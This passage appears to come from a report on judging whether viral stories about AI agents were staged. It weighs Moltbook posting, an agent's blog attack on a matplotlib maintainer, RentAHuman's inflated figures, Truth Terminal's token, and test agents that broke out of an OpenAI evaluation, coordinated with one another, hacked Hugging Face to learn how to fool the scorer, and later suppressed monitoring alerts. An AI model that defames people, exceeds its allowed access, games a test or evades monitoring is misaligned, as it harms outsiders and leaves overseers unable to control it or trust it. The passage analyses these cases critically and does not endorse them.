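- Its hourly posting is more uneven than that of 90% of the sample.
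- It posts more than 90% of the time at weekends.

This relies on people sleeping at night, but midnight in New York is early afternoon in Singapore, so an owner there could direct an agent all day without triggering the first condition. An agent on a laptop that its owner shuts every night could meet the second condition without any direction.

All these tests rate accounts, not single posts. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) concludes that no method can determine whether an individual Moltbook post was autonomous or directed, although patterns across many agents can be informative.

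### Configuration files as evidence

A configuration file gives more direct evidence, because it may contain the instruction itself. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes Moltbook agents as "closer to directed personas than independent actors" because people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. This slightly overstates human control, since the study counts MEMORY.md as a human-written file, and OpenClaw agents write much of it themselves.

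Interviews with owners suggest that most set a direction and leave the individual posts to the agent. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) finds that users influenced their agents through the material, aims and limits they supplied. One user considered using an agent as a "brand ambassador". Another user's agent said of the arrangement, "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine". According to the study, such descriptions also reflect how the users had configured their agents.

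Someone other than the owner may have written the decisive instruction. Moltbook's staff could change the behaviour of thousands of agents by editing the checklist that the agents fetched from the site. After Moltbook told agents on 14 February not to promote cryptocurrency in its main forum, the number of such posts there fell by 83%, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. Their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because posting of all kinds declined. General advice, such as to upvote good posts, had no visible effect until it became a step in the checklist. If many agents take up the same habit on the same day, a recent change in the site's instructions is the first explanation to check.

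If the file contains an explicit order to do what made the news, that is strong evidence that a person directed the episode. The lack of such an order is much weaker evidence that the agent acted by itself, because the owner may have given the order in a private message or deleted it before publishing the file. The agent may also have rewritten parts of the file, and a single copy does not show who wrote which line.

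### MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh

The MJ Rathbun case has more of this evidence than most, including timing records, a configuration file and a statement from the operator. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Willison (2026) writes that the account was answering a request labelled "Good first issue" and that Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission. Matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions, and the maintainers had reserved this task for beginners. The account responded with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of "gatekeeping".

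In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, Shambaugh thought it self-evident that an AI had written and uploaded the text. He saw two ways this could have happened. A person might have asked for the attack or written in SOUL.md that the agent should retaliate when crossed. Or the behaviour might have resulted from a harmless-looking file, perhaps after the agent had edited it. He asked readers to help analyse the timing of the account's activity.

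A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's activity data. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack 8 hours into that 59-hour stretch. Shambaugh considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. He disregarded a chart of the account's activity by time of day, because the agent was often replying to people and the chart probably reflected when Americans were awake.

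The 59 hours make it very unlikely that one person typed everything, but an operator could still have sent a single message on the first night and then left the agent alone. Shambaugh acknowledged that it was still unclear whether the operator had directed the attack.

Sceptics focused on that gap. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* referred to "the alleged AI agent" and noted how much human activity on Moltbook had passed for AI behaviour. Daniel Feenberg, commenting on Schneier's blog post about the case, *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt.

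Shambaugh had pointed out that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if a user asked for one on their websites. A commenter on his blog replied that the operator would have asked for "an emotional response arguing against discrimination" rather than a hit piece, and a chatbot might well supply that. Another commenter suspected that a person was role-playing through the agent, because the attack was too different in tone from the rest of the agent's blog.

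### What the operator disclosed

The operator then came forward anonymously in a statement that Shambaugh quotes at length. In it, the operator described setting up an OpenClaw agent as a "social experiment", to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. According to the operator, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and used models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it did. The operator had told it to schedule its own routine work, create a website and blog often about what it was doing.

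After that, by the operator's account, they supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, though their sentence about telling the agent what to say lacks a "not", presumably by accident. When the agent reported that people were angry, the operator told it only to "act more professional".

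The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* notes that the operator apologised to Shambaugh "if" the experiment had harmed him, and that the operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

The operator also published the agent's instruction file, SOUL.md. It contains no instruction to attack anyone, and one line is an instruction not to be "an asshole". But it also describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you". When the agent's code was rejected because the agent was an AI, those instructions made a public quarrel fairly likely, whether or not the operator foresaw one.

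It is less clear who wrote the combative lines. Misspellings such as "Your a scientific programming God!" suggest that a person wrote some of them, while others read as if a model did. The file includes an invitation for the agent to update it, and the operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech had appeared. The agent published a matching copy on its blog, without the last few lines, but this is weak corroboration because the operator could post there too.

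After the disclosure, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had written it or prompted it in an ordinary chat session. To support the 5% estimate, he cited Li's study as showing that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity, but Li did not measure that.

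Much of his evidence for the 75% scenario, in which the agent acted on its own, only counts against the 5% scenario, in which a person wrote the post. The attack appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written it, it contained invented facts, and its style was typical of a language model. All of this would be equally true if the operator had typed "write a post about this maintainer" and left the rest to the agent.

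The evidence separating the first two possibilities is weaker. The agent later posted an apology and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if its operator had been trolling. Nobody had much reason to expect the post to go viral. The agent also commented on GitHub that its operator's guidance had come only after the incident, but the comment was muddled about who had deployed the agent, and Shambaugh advised against relying on the comment.

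However, the operator is anonymous, had a reason to play down their own part, and could have messaged the agent at any time during the 59 hours. Someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency token within two hours of the story taking off, which would have given an operator a motive, but Shambaugh thinks opportunists probably created it. His 75% estimate is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the operator's own account.

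If the operator told the truth, the incident was unplanned, and the agent chose the target, the argument and the moment of publication. The operator had decided that the agent would have a blog, post often and publish without review, and may also have chosen the belligerent tone. Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh had asked to see the history of SOUL.md, which might have shown who wrote which lines and when. The operator released only one version, with selected quotations from the messages but no full log.

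## Finding out who gains

Few owners publish the records that would show who directed an agent. It is much easier to find out what the people around a story are selling, and whether a viral post would help them sell it.

Different people gain in different ways, and some gain sooner than others. A start-up wants users and investors, and a story that spreads for a week can bring it both. Someone who holds a crypto token named after an agent profits as soon as the price goes up, and can sell before anyone has checked the story. Influencers and the agencies that recruit them may earn a fee for each post, whether or not it is true. News sites live on attention, and both a scare and its debunking attract readers. (AI laboratories may also gain from alarming news about their own models, though they are harder to check because they hold most of the evidence.)

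### RentAHuman's numbers

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents supposedly hire people for tasks in the physical world. Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, launched it in early February 2026, days after Moltbook. People create profiles listing their skills and hourly rates. An agent can book someone directly or post a "bounty", a task advert that people can apply to. Agents connect through the site's API or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools. People can also post bounties themselves from an ordinary web page.

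From the start, the site's main boast was the number of people for hire. Liteplo announced more than 130 on the first day. Two days later the site claimed over 73,000, but Wilkins could see only 83 profiles (*New Site Lets AI Rent Human Bodies*, Futurism). Within two weeks the claim had reached 539,000, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026). RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, now claims more than 787,000.

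Y Combinator, an investor in young start-ups, took the three-person company into its Spring 2026 batch. According to Liteplo's profile on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, the company reached 500,000 users and $20,000 of monthly recurring revenue in two weeks. The page does not give the source of the revenue. The site offered job seekers "verification" for $10 a month, promising to show them to agents more often. If 2,000 people, 0.4% of the claimed users, had signed up, their fees would have made up the whole $20,000 without an agent hiring anyone.

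The homepage also advertised 12,049 "total bounties" in February. Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded every public listing on 20 February and found 303. Those listings offered exactly 12,049 places for workers, so the site was almost certainly counting places. An advertisement for 500 people to follow a social media account would have counted as 500 bounties.

### Who was doing the hiring

People seem to have posted most of the jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 67.3% of the listings came through the web page and 32.7% through the API or MCP. These figures don't show exactly how many listings came from people and how many from agents, since a person can use the API and a program can operate a web browser.

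In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) later used the site's employer labels to classify 779 task listings from 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Of these, 676 had a "human" label and 72 had a label naming an agent or bot, and those 72 came from only 20 displayed names. The labels probably understate the use of software, because 300 of the 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected in February had a "human" label, including nearly all those that had arrived through the API or MCP. But even by the higher estimate, people are the main customers of RentAHuman, which became famous for its AI employers. YeckehZaare also searched two rival sites and found one listing between them, which suggests that few agents anywhere were trying to hire people.

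Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, tried to get work on RentAHuman in its first weeks. Wilkins recounts in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* that Rogers offered himself at $20 an hour and then at $5, but no agent contacted him. He applied for a $10 bounty to listen to a podcast and post about it, and heard nothing. Then an agent accepted him almost at once for a $110 job delivering flowers to Anthropic. The delivery turned out to be a marketing stunt for an AI start-up, and Rogers stopped replying. The agent sent him ten more messages within a day, sometimes only half an hour apart, and then began emailing him at work.

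The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes Rogers's last attempt, a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each. He took a taxi to collect them, but the contact changed the meeting point during the ride, and the flyers weren't ready when he arrived. He made no money in two days, and every task he tried was advertising for AI start-ups.

The flower delivery shows how a staged story can be accurate in every detail. Software probably did send those messages, since few people would write to a stranger every half hour about flowers. If Rogers had made the delivery, the start-up could have posted a photograph and truthfully said that an AI agent had hired a man to take flowers to Anthropic. Readers could not have known that the company wanted the delivery for publicity.

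Many of RentAHuman's success stories look similar. In *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a…*, Wilkins calls holding a sign in public the site's "go-to gig". During launch week, one bounty offered $100 for a photograph of the worker with a sign reading "AN AI PAID ME TO HOLD THIS SIGN". Later the front page showed a man with a similar sign at Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo. The worker did the job and may have been paid, but the job produced only an advertisement for the idea that AI hires people. RentAHuman now sells sign campaigns to anyone who wants a message displayed on a busy corner.

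Wilkins also followed a more elaborate stunt in March, when an agent called Lobsty Klawfman hired Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez, a content creator in Mexico, to release a lobster into the sea. The agent's anonymous handlers told Wilkins that it had come up with the idea itself and picked Alvarez from about 70 candidates. But Lobsty could not see photographs or video, so the handlers described them to it. When they reported that Alvarez's clip had missed the moment of release, Lobsty scolded him in public. To people following on X, an AI boss seemed to be inspecting its worker's footage, but the handlers had inspected it and told the agent what was missing.

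The stunt ended in a dispute about money. Lobsty announced that it had released $270 to Alvarez, who complained that he had worked for two days without pay. The handlers blamed the website and insisted that they had sent the payment. Hardly anyone liked the posts, and the handlers never gave their names, so it is hard to see what anybody gained.

### Die Zeit's investigation

The German newspaper Die Zeit published the most damaging investigation of RentAHuman. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) summarises it in English. Artificial Studio sells AI image and video tools and ends the article by recommending them.

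The journalist Eva Wolfangel used data that the researcher Christopher Helm had downloaded from the site's unprotected database in February. Of 500,000 profiles, more than 400,000 were duplicates, and two-thirds of the rest contained no further information. Every profile showed zero "Total Bookings". Helm then contacted hundreds of users, some of whom had paid for verification, and none had received a job.

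Wolfangel also looked into Memeothy, the agent known for founding a religion on Moltbook, which had supposedly hired several people through RentAHuman. Three of them told her that they had approached Memeothy themselves and made the arrangement in private messages on X. When Die Zeit wrote to Memeothy through RentAHuman, Memeothy took more than a week to answer and suggested moving to X because of "technical problems". Artificial Studio treats the delay as a sign of a human author. The delay is weak evidence, much weaker than the three workers' statements, because an agent also stops replying when its owner switches it off.

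Artificial Studio's claim of "zero completed jobs" may be slightly overstated. The bookings column may have counted only direct bookings, not bounties, which were the only kind of work Rogers came close to getting. On 20 February, 37 bounties were marked as completed, though 35 had no record of a hired worker. A few jobs probably were done, and perhaps most of them involved signs.

Some independent evidence suggests that the head count was inflated. *RentAHuman Agentic Marketplace Leak Exposes 187K User Emails*, by the security vendor PointGuard AI, describes a database that was open in March and contained 187,714 email addresses. That is more than the roughly 100,000 distinct profiles that Helm's figures allow for, but far fewer than the site was advertising.

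Liteplo and his co-founder, Patricia Tani, did not answer Die Zeit's questions. Artificial Studio claims that their real aim was to sell the web address at a profit, and cites a post of 11 February in which Liteplo said the site could become "the most profitable domain trade of the decade". One post is weak evidence of this, especially from a founder who jokes about his company. When someone told him that RentAHuman was a good idea but dystopian, he replied "lmao yep". The company later joined Y Combinator and has kept the site running, which looks more like an attempt to build a business than a quick resale. Either way, the founders benefited from attention whether or not any agent hired anyone.

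### Tokens and Truth Terminal

Crypto tokens let more people profit from a stunt, and sooner. Liteplo has said that RentAHuman has no token and plans none, according to TechStory. But some owners on Moltbook stood to gain from tokens named after their agents.

The best-documented case is Truth Terminal, an X account that began posting in June 2024, with a language model writing the posts. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, could change its code or shut it down at any time, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. In July, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen bargained with the bot in public and sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* quotes Ayrey as saying at the time that the bot's "tweets are its own", but that he filtered them before posting "to check for isms and infohazards", meaning roughly prejudice and dangerous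 information.

Truth Terminal posted for months about goatse, an obscene internet meme that two chatbots had revived in a conversation. It had excerpts of that conversation to work from. DL News reports that the posts inspired an anonymous third party to create a token called GOAT. Truth Terminal endorsed the token in October 2024, and the price rose sharply. Protos put its total market value above $150 million on a Monday and $225 million the next day. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* put it just under $300 million soon afterwards, with more than $500,000 in the bot's own wallet. It had passed $1 billion by 17 November, according to *Truth Terminal* (2024), a reconstruction of events on the forum LessWrong.

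Many traders believed that an AI with Andreessen's money had invented its own currency. Ayrey said that neither he nor the bot had created GOAT, and that the bot was only partly autonomous. But *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), a podcast from its funder's investment firm, introduced the bot as an "autonomous chatbot" that generates its content "independently", which is hard to reconcile with Ayrey's filter.

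Ayrey also held GOAT tokens and approved the bot's posts, so he could profit from their effect on the token's price. Readers know this only because he disclosed his holding. According to IQ.wiki, he said on 21 October that he had 1.25 million tokens, which he described as gifts he had not traded. He added that he hoped to benefit from the token but would not trade on inside knowledge.

The time a token was created is better evidence of who started a story than the token's existence, because anyone can create one around somebody else's news, as an opportunist probably did with the RATHBUN token. Public blockchains record when a token was created and which wallets bought it first. A token created before the agent's supposedly spontaneous outburst deserves more suspicion than one created afterwards, particularly if the early buyers sold at the peak.

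### How to buy a viral story

The hoax about OpenAI's Super Bowl advertisement shows how somebody can pay for a story to spread. No AI agent took part, but the same methods would work for a story about one. In February 2026, a Reddit user claimed that OpenAI had scrapped an advertisement for a new device. A video of the supposed advertisement then appeared, showing the actor Alexander Skarsgård wearing earbuds and prodding a shiny orb. Well-known people, including Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian, posted about it, and thousands of posts on X followed.

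Beforehand, in early February, a marketing agency called BrandWorks offered at least three technology influencers money for posts about a Super Bowl campaign, according to extracts from a Business Insider report carried by Briefly. The agency, which advertises "viral launch campaigns" for technology companies, described the campaign as a partnership with OpenAI. The Verge Today (2026), in a copy of a report by The Verge, mentions another offer, apparently of $1,146.12 for promoting a single tweet. At that rate, twenty posts would cost about $23,000.

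Whoever planned the hoax also prepared sources for anyone who looked further. One was a fake headline from the trade magazine Ad Age, which the magazine disowned. The Reddit account had an older history, but it didn't fit the role its user was playing, because a year earlier the user had been trying to find clients for a bookkeeping business in Santa Monica.

Marketing Brew (2026) confirmed with Skarsgård's representative that the footage was real, although OpenAI's marketing chief called the video "fake news" and many people would have assumed that AI had generated it. Marketing Brew could not establish who had hired the film star for the false advertisement. OpenAI, the obvious beneficiary, denied any connection.

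### Why exposure may not matter

Anyone who plans such a stunt must expect that someone may expose it. A simple calculation shows why they might go ahead anyway. The stunt pays if the gain minus the cost is greater than the chance of exposure times the loss from exposure:

*G* − *C* > *p* × *L*

In an invented example, a stunt brings in $100,000 and costs $5,000, for a profit of $95,000. There is an 80% chance that someone exposes it, and exposure would cost $50,000, so the expected loss from exposure is $40,000. The stunt still nets $55,000 on average, and it would net $45,000 even if exposure were certain. At an 80% chance of exposure, the loss from being exposed would have to exceed $118,750 for the stunt to lose money on average.

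This assumes that the organisers keep the gain after the truth comes out. If exposure also meant losing the gain, they would have only a 20% chance of keeping the $100,000, and the same stunt would lose $25,000 on average. It therefore matters a great deal whether they can collect before they are exposed. A token holder can sell within hours and an influencer keeps the fee, so both keep their gains even if the stunt is exposed the following week. A start-up that hopes to raise money in six months has more to fear, unless its investors care more about the attention than about how the company got it.

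RentAHuman's record suggests that exposure did it little harm. Rogers called the site an extension of the "circular AI hype machine", and Futurism mocked it repeatedly. The homepage now displays the logos of both Wired and Futurism under "As featured in", and Liteplo's Y Combinator profile lists both as having featured the company. Visitors who see the logos learn that famous publications wrote about RentAHuman, but not what they wrote. The profile also still lists 500,000 users, months after Helm's analysis of the duplicates. Outsiders can't tell how the company would have done without the bad press, and the reported growth in profiles since then is the company's own count.

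Corrections also don't reach everyone who heard the story. In June, Al Bayan reported in the headline of *700 ألف موظف يعملون لدى رجل الأعمال "الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) that AI had 700,000 employees, treating a doubtful count of profiles as a count of jobs. In October, about seven months after Die Zeit's investigation, iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) introduced Argentine readers to the platform where AI agents can hire people. A news site gets a new story from an old claim, the company gets new visitors, and neither pays for it.

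The debunking may be part of the plan. TenthBit always intended to reveal that it had staged the 2015 robot protest, because the reveal would let it name its app. In the formula, exposure that brings useful attention makes *L* negative, so the organisers have a reason to hope that someone catches them. Legal penalties would raise *L*, but only where someone enforces them. Some of the loss also falls on other people, such as the job seekers who paid $10 a month, and the organisers have no reason to count that.

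### A motive is not proof

Somebody gains from almost every story about AI agents, including the true ones. A motive is evidence of staging only to the extent that it is more common behind staged stories than real ones, and the difference may be small in a field full of companies looking for money. People who debunk such stories also have interests, as Artificial Studio's sales pitch shows.

Readers who look for a beneficiary can also miss a stunt. The Super Bowl video was certainly staged, but its sponsor remained unknown, and Lobsty's handlers had no obvious product. A reader who trusted every story without a visible seller would have believed both.

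The founders' motives do not explain all the activity on RentAHuman. Mehta and Deshkumar describe a $90 bounty in which an agent with the display name "Bubo Dangerson" sought a designer for a robot shell and wrote "I need a body". The line would work well as a screenshot, and RentAHuman would gain if it spread. But the bounty also gave dimensions, screw positions and holes for a camera, and the account posted in quick bursts. Mehta and Deshkumar consider this consistent with an agent writing by itself. Its operator may still have asked for a robot body, but nothing connects the bounty to the site's founders.

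Other listings had no publicity value. A system called GroundAssist posted at least seven bounties through the API, asking workers to phone an organisation and report what they learned. Some of the return addresses it gave began with 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself, so a worker who followed the instructions would have sent the report to their own machine. A hoaxer would gain nothing from this mistake, and a person checking the advertisement before it was posted would probably have noticed it. Somebody presumably built GroundAssist and decided what it should find out. But it does look like a case of software hiring people for a dull job, even though the site's owners had good reason to exaggerate how often that happened.

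## Judging a company's report that its own AI misbehaved

When an AI company reports that its own model misbehaved, the company usually holds most of the evidence and may profit from the news. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is the best case to study, because many people dismissed it as a stunt at the time and much evidence has come out since.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a set of test problems that measures how well an AI can exploit software flaws. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its public models, and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents had no direct internet access, but some found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they reached internal datasets and login credentials.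 Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the models it offers to the public.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had a task that could not be solved in the intended way. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got them. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

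The order in which people found out matters for judging the story. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, takes most of these dates from OpenAI's report of 26 August.

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents set up the message board |
| 11–13 | The attack is at its height |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
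| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents did it |
| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

### The marketing reading

Sceptics could read several parts of OpenAI's announcement as promotion. Titled "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation" (OpenAI, 2026), it describes "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and mentions that one of the models was "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol. It includes a chart comparing AI models' performance in long hacking exercises, encourages security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models, and closes with a grateful quotation from Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face.

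Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, called the announcement "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. He wrote on LinkedIn that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers would have written his press release, not his marketing team. Heather Ceylan, the chief information security officer of the software company Box, thought the story was too clean because it made both companies look good. OpenAI could show off a frightening capability while appearing responsible, and Hugging Face could champion open collaboration on safety. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, objected to the phrase "going rogue", which he thinks makes a program seem almost alive and shifts the blame onto it. He called the announcement "very good storytelling" that works because journalists are on deadline.

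None of these three denies that the intrusion happened. Hutchins thinks the truth is worse than the headlines, because OpenAI removed the guardrails, ran the models in a badly sealed environment and didn't watch them closely enough to stop them.

Ilia Kolochenko, who runs the security company ImmuniWeb, went further. In August, after Anthropic and Meta had reported similar incidents, he told The Register that at least some of them appeared to be "part of a well-orchestrated marketing campaign". Page (2026), in *Meta latest to tell world its AI agent wandered out*, adds that he put the supposed escapes down to poorly isolated test environments. A campaign that somebody orchestrated would be more than spin. But his technical point concerns how the models got out, and it assumes that they did. (ImmuniWeb reposted the passage on its own website, so the scepticism brought some publicity too.)

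The claim that OpenAI invented the whole incident came mostly from people commenting online. Within days of the announcement, Alderson wrote in *The first known runaway AI agent* that in most of the commentary he had read, people took it for a marketing stunt.

The critics' points make a better argument together than separately. Without inventing anything, OpenAI could have run a careless test, found out what its agents had done, and described the result in the way most likely to impress customers who worry about hackers. The legal risk may also have been smaller than it looked because, as Hutchins points out, the crime is knowingly hacking a website, and OpenAI might not have intended to attack Hugging Face. Proof that the intrusion happened cannot refute this version of the marketing explanation, which accepts that it did.

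### The case against a stunt

Alderson doubts that the incident was a joint publicity campaign, mainly because of the order of events. Hugging Face published its report five days before OpenAI's announcement and did not name OpenAI. The report also praised open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the safety filters on commercial models had blocked Hugging Face's investigators from analysing the attack. OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it would be unlikely to include that praise in a joint campaign. Alderson also struggled to think of a worse headline for OpenAI than one about a dangerous AI escaping from a lab.

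Willison (2026), in *The first known runaway AI agent*, also found the event technically plausible. He had been puzzled that OpenAI failed to notice the breach, but found the mistake easier to imagine once he considered the scale of its testing. OpenAI was probably running a huge number of tests at once, with almost unlimited budgets and instructions to attack things.

Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, argued on X that no company would advertise a product that "sometimes goes out of control and commits multiple felonies". *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* (Weiß, 2026) quotes him and another X user, JD Pressman, who pointed out that a stunt would have required Hugging Face to lie to the police. Pressman's argument is better, because filing a false police report is a serious risk for a company to take to help another company's marketing. Miles relies on a guess about what companies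 regard as good publicity, and OpenAI's announcement did present the break-in partly as evidence of what its models could do.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander lists the mitigating factors: the test itself invited hacking, the guardrails were off, and OpenAI may have botched the test environment. He still counts the episode as misalignment, meaning that the AI pursued its assigned goal in a way its makers did not want. Law enforcement already knew about the break-in, and he considers whether OpenAI confessed because it expected investigators to find it out. If so, OpenAI deserves less credit for candour, but it would have had no reason to confess early unless the break-in had happened.

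Weiß also quotes Casey Newton of Platformer, who complained that arguments such as "it's just marketing" are "invitations to stop thinking about AI". Alderson worried that if technologists wrongly dismiss a real attack, they will not prepare for the next one.

### Four checks on the company's story

Arguments about OpenAI's motives are hard to settle because the same headline can hurt the company's reputation and advertise its product. Evidence that would be difficult to produce if the event had not happened is more useful. A reader can check whether a victim reported the event first, whether outsiders saw the logs, whether disclosure exposed the company to legal or commercial harm, and whether later revelations embarrassed the company.

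In this case a victim reported the incident first. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company did not know which model the system used, and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered the break-in on 20 July, a day before OpenAI came forward.

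OpenAI says it first contacted Hugging Face about the breach on 17 July, so Hugging Face had written its report without OpenAI's help. Some details in that report match what OpenAI's records later showed. Hugging Face wrote that the intruder had moved through its systems over a weekend and seemed to use software built for security research. METR, working from OpenAI's logs, found that most of the agents on the message board had joined the attack by the afternoon of Saturday 11 July, and that they came from a security test.

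Hugging Face had its own interests in reporting the break-in. Its business is built around open models, and its report advises other companies to keep one ready for emergencies. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Delangue also asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences. These interests might lead the company to dramatise a break-in, but they are a poor reason to invent one, because it hosts users' files and has to persuade them that those files are safe.

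A second company, the cloud provider Modal, later confirmed part of the story. It said that the agents had used an application belonging to one of its customers, according to Gil (2026) in *OpenAI Says Its Rogue AI Agent Didn’t Just Hack Hugging Face*. Modal stressed that its platform was secure, and it would presumably have preferred to stay out of the news.

Outsiders also saw the logs. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents at work, including the agents' written reasoning. They also learned what OpenAI had told the agents to do, evidence that most stories about rogue agents lack. OpenAI had limited each agent to one specified vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail the test. Many agents joined the attack even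 though they had noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task. This is strong evidence that OpenAI did not direct the episode.

METR was open about the limits of its investigation:

- OpenAI set the dates and questions that it covered. The agents' misbehaviour in earlier training was out of scope, and so was their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information. METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.
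- METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and spent roughly $400,000 worth.
- The transcripts were too long for people to read in the time available, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis.

The investigators added that they had not wanted to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some of their wording, but they stood by their conclusions. These limits leave a lot of room for doubt about how badly the agents behaved and how well OpenAI responded, but less about whether the attack took place, because a company that controls the scope of an inquiry will normally use that control to keep embarrassing things out.

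OpenAI has faced considerable legal consequences. Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in August. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states with similar demands. California sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public, and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

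A lawsuit filed in November can't show what OpenAI expected in July. Harm to the company is evidence against a stunt only if the company could foresee it, since people who plan stunts also miscalculate. But OpenAI knew on 21 July that Hugging Face had gone to the police, so it must have expected some kind of investigation. The lawsuit also doesn't independently confirm the event, because California draws partly on what OpenAI has published.

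The commercial effect is harder to judge. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, said in August that the incidents had eroded trust in the leading models and that buyers were giving more weight to security, but he gave no sales figures. The incidents may also have impressed some customers.

Most of the facts that emerged later embarrassed OpenAI. On 28 July it disclosed that the agents had also got into accounts on four other services. In its August report, OpenAI conceded that it did not learn of the breach for a week and that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). In the autumn, as Boone recounts, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress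 alerts and disable monitoring. By the time California sued, Bonta was calling the Hugging Face hack one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

If OpenAI regarded rogue agents as good advertising, it had little reason to keep quiet about the wiki incident. Someone who thinks the Hugging Face disclosure was marketing could answer that a hijacked forum is less impressive than a hacked AI company, so only the hack was worth announcing. But the silence is easier to explain if OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack because it expected to be found out.

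It also helps to know whether anyone with nothing to sell has seen similar behaviour, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents in one of the institute's own tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, with 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and, according to Pinsent Masons, had not told them explicitly what they were forbidden to do there. The agents therefore had nothing to escape from, so the result cannot confirm what happened at Hugging Face. It does make OpenAI's story less surprising, because one of the same models had attacked outsiders during the institute's test.

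### How far separate pieces of evidence add up

A small calculation shows how such evidence should affect a reader who starts out undecided. For each piece of evidence, the reader estimates how much likelier it would be if the event was real than if the company had invented it. The starting odds are then multiplied by each of these ratios in turn:

*odds afterwards* = *odds before* × *first ratio* × *second ratio*

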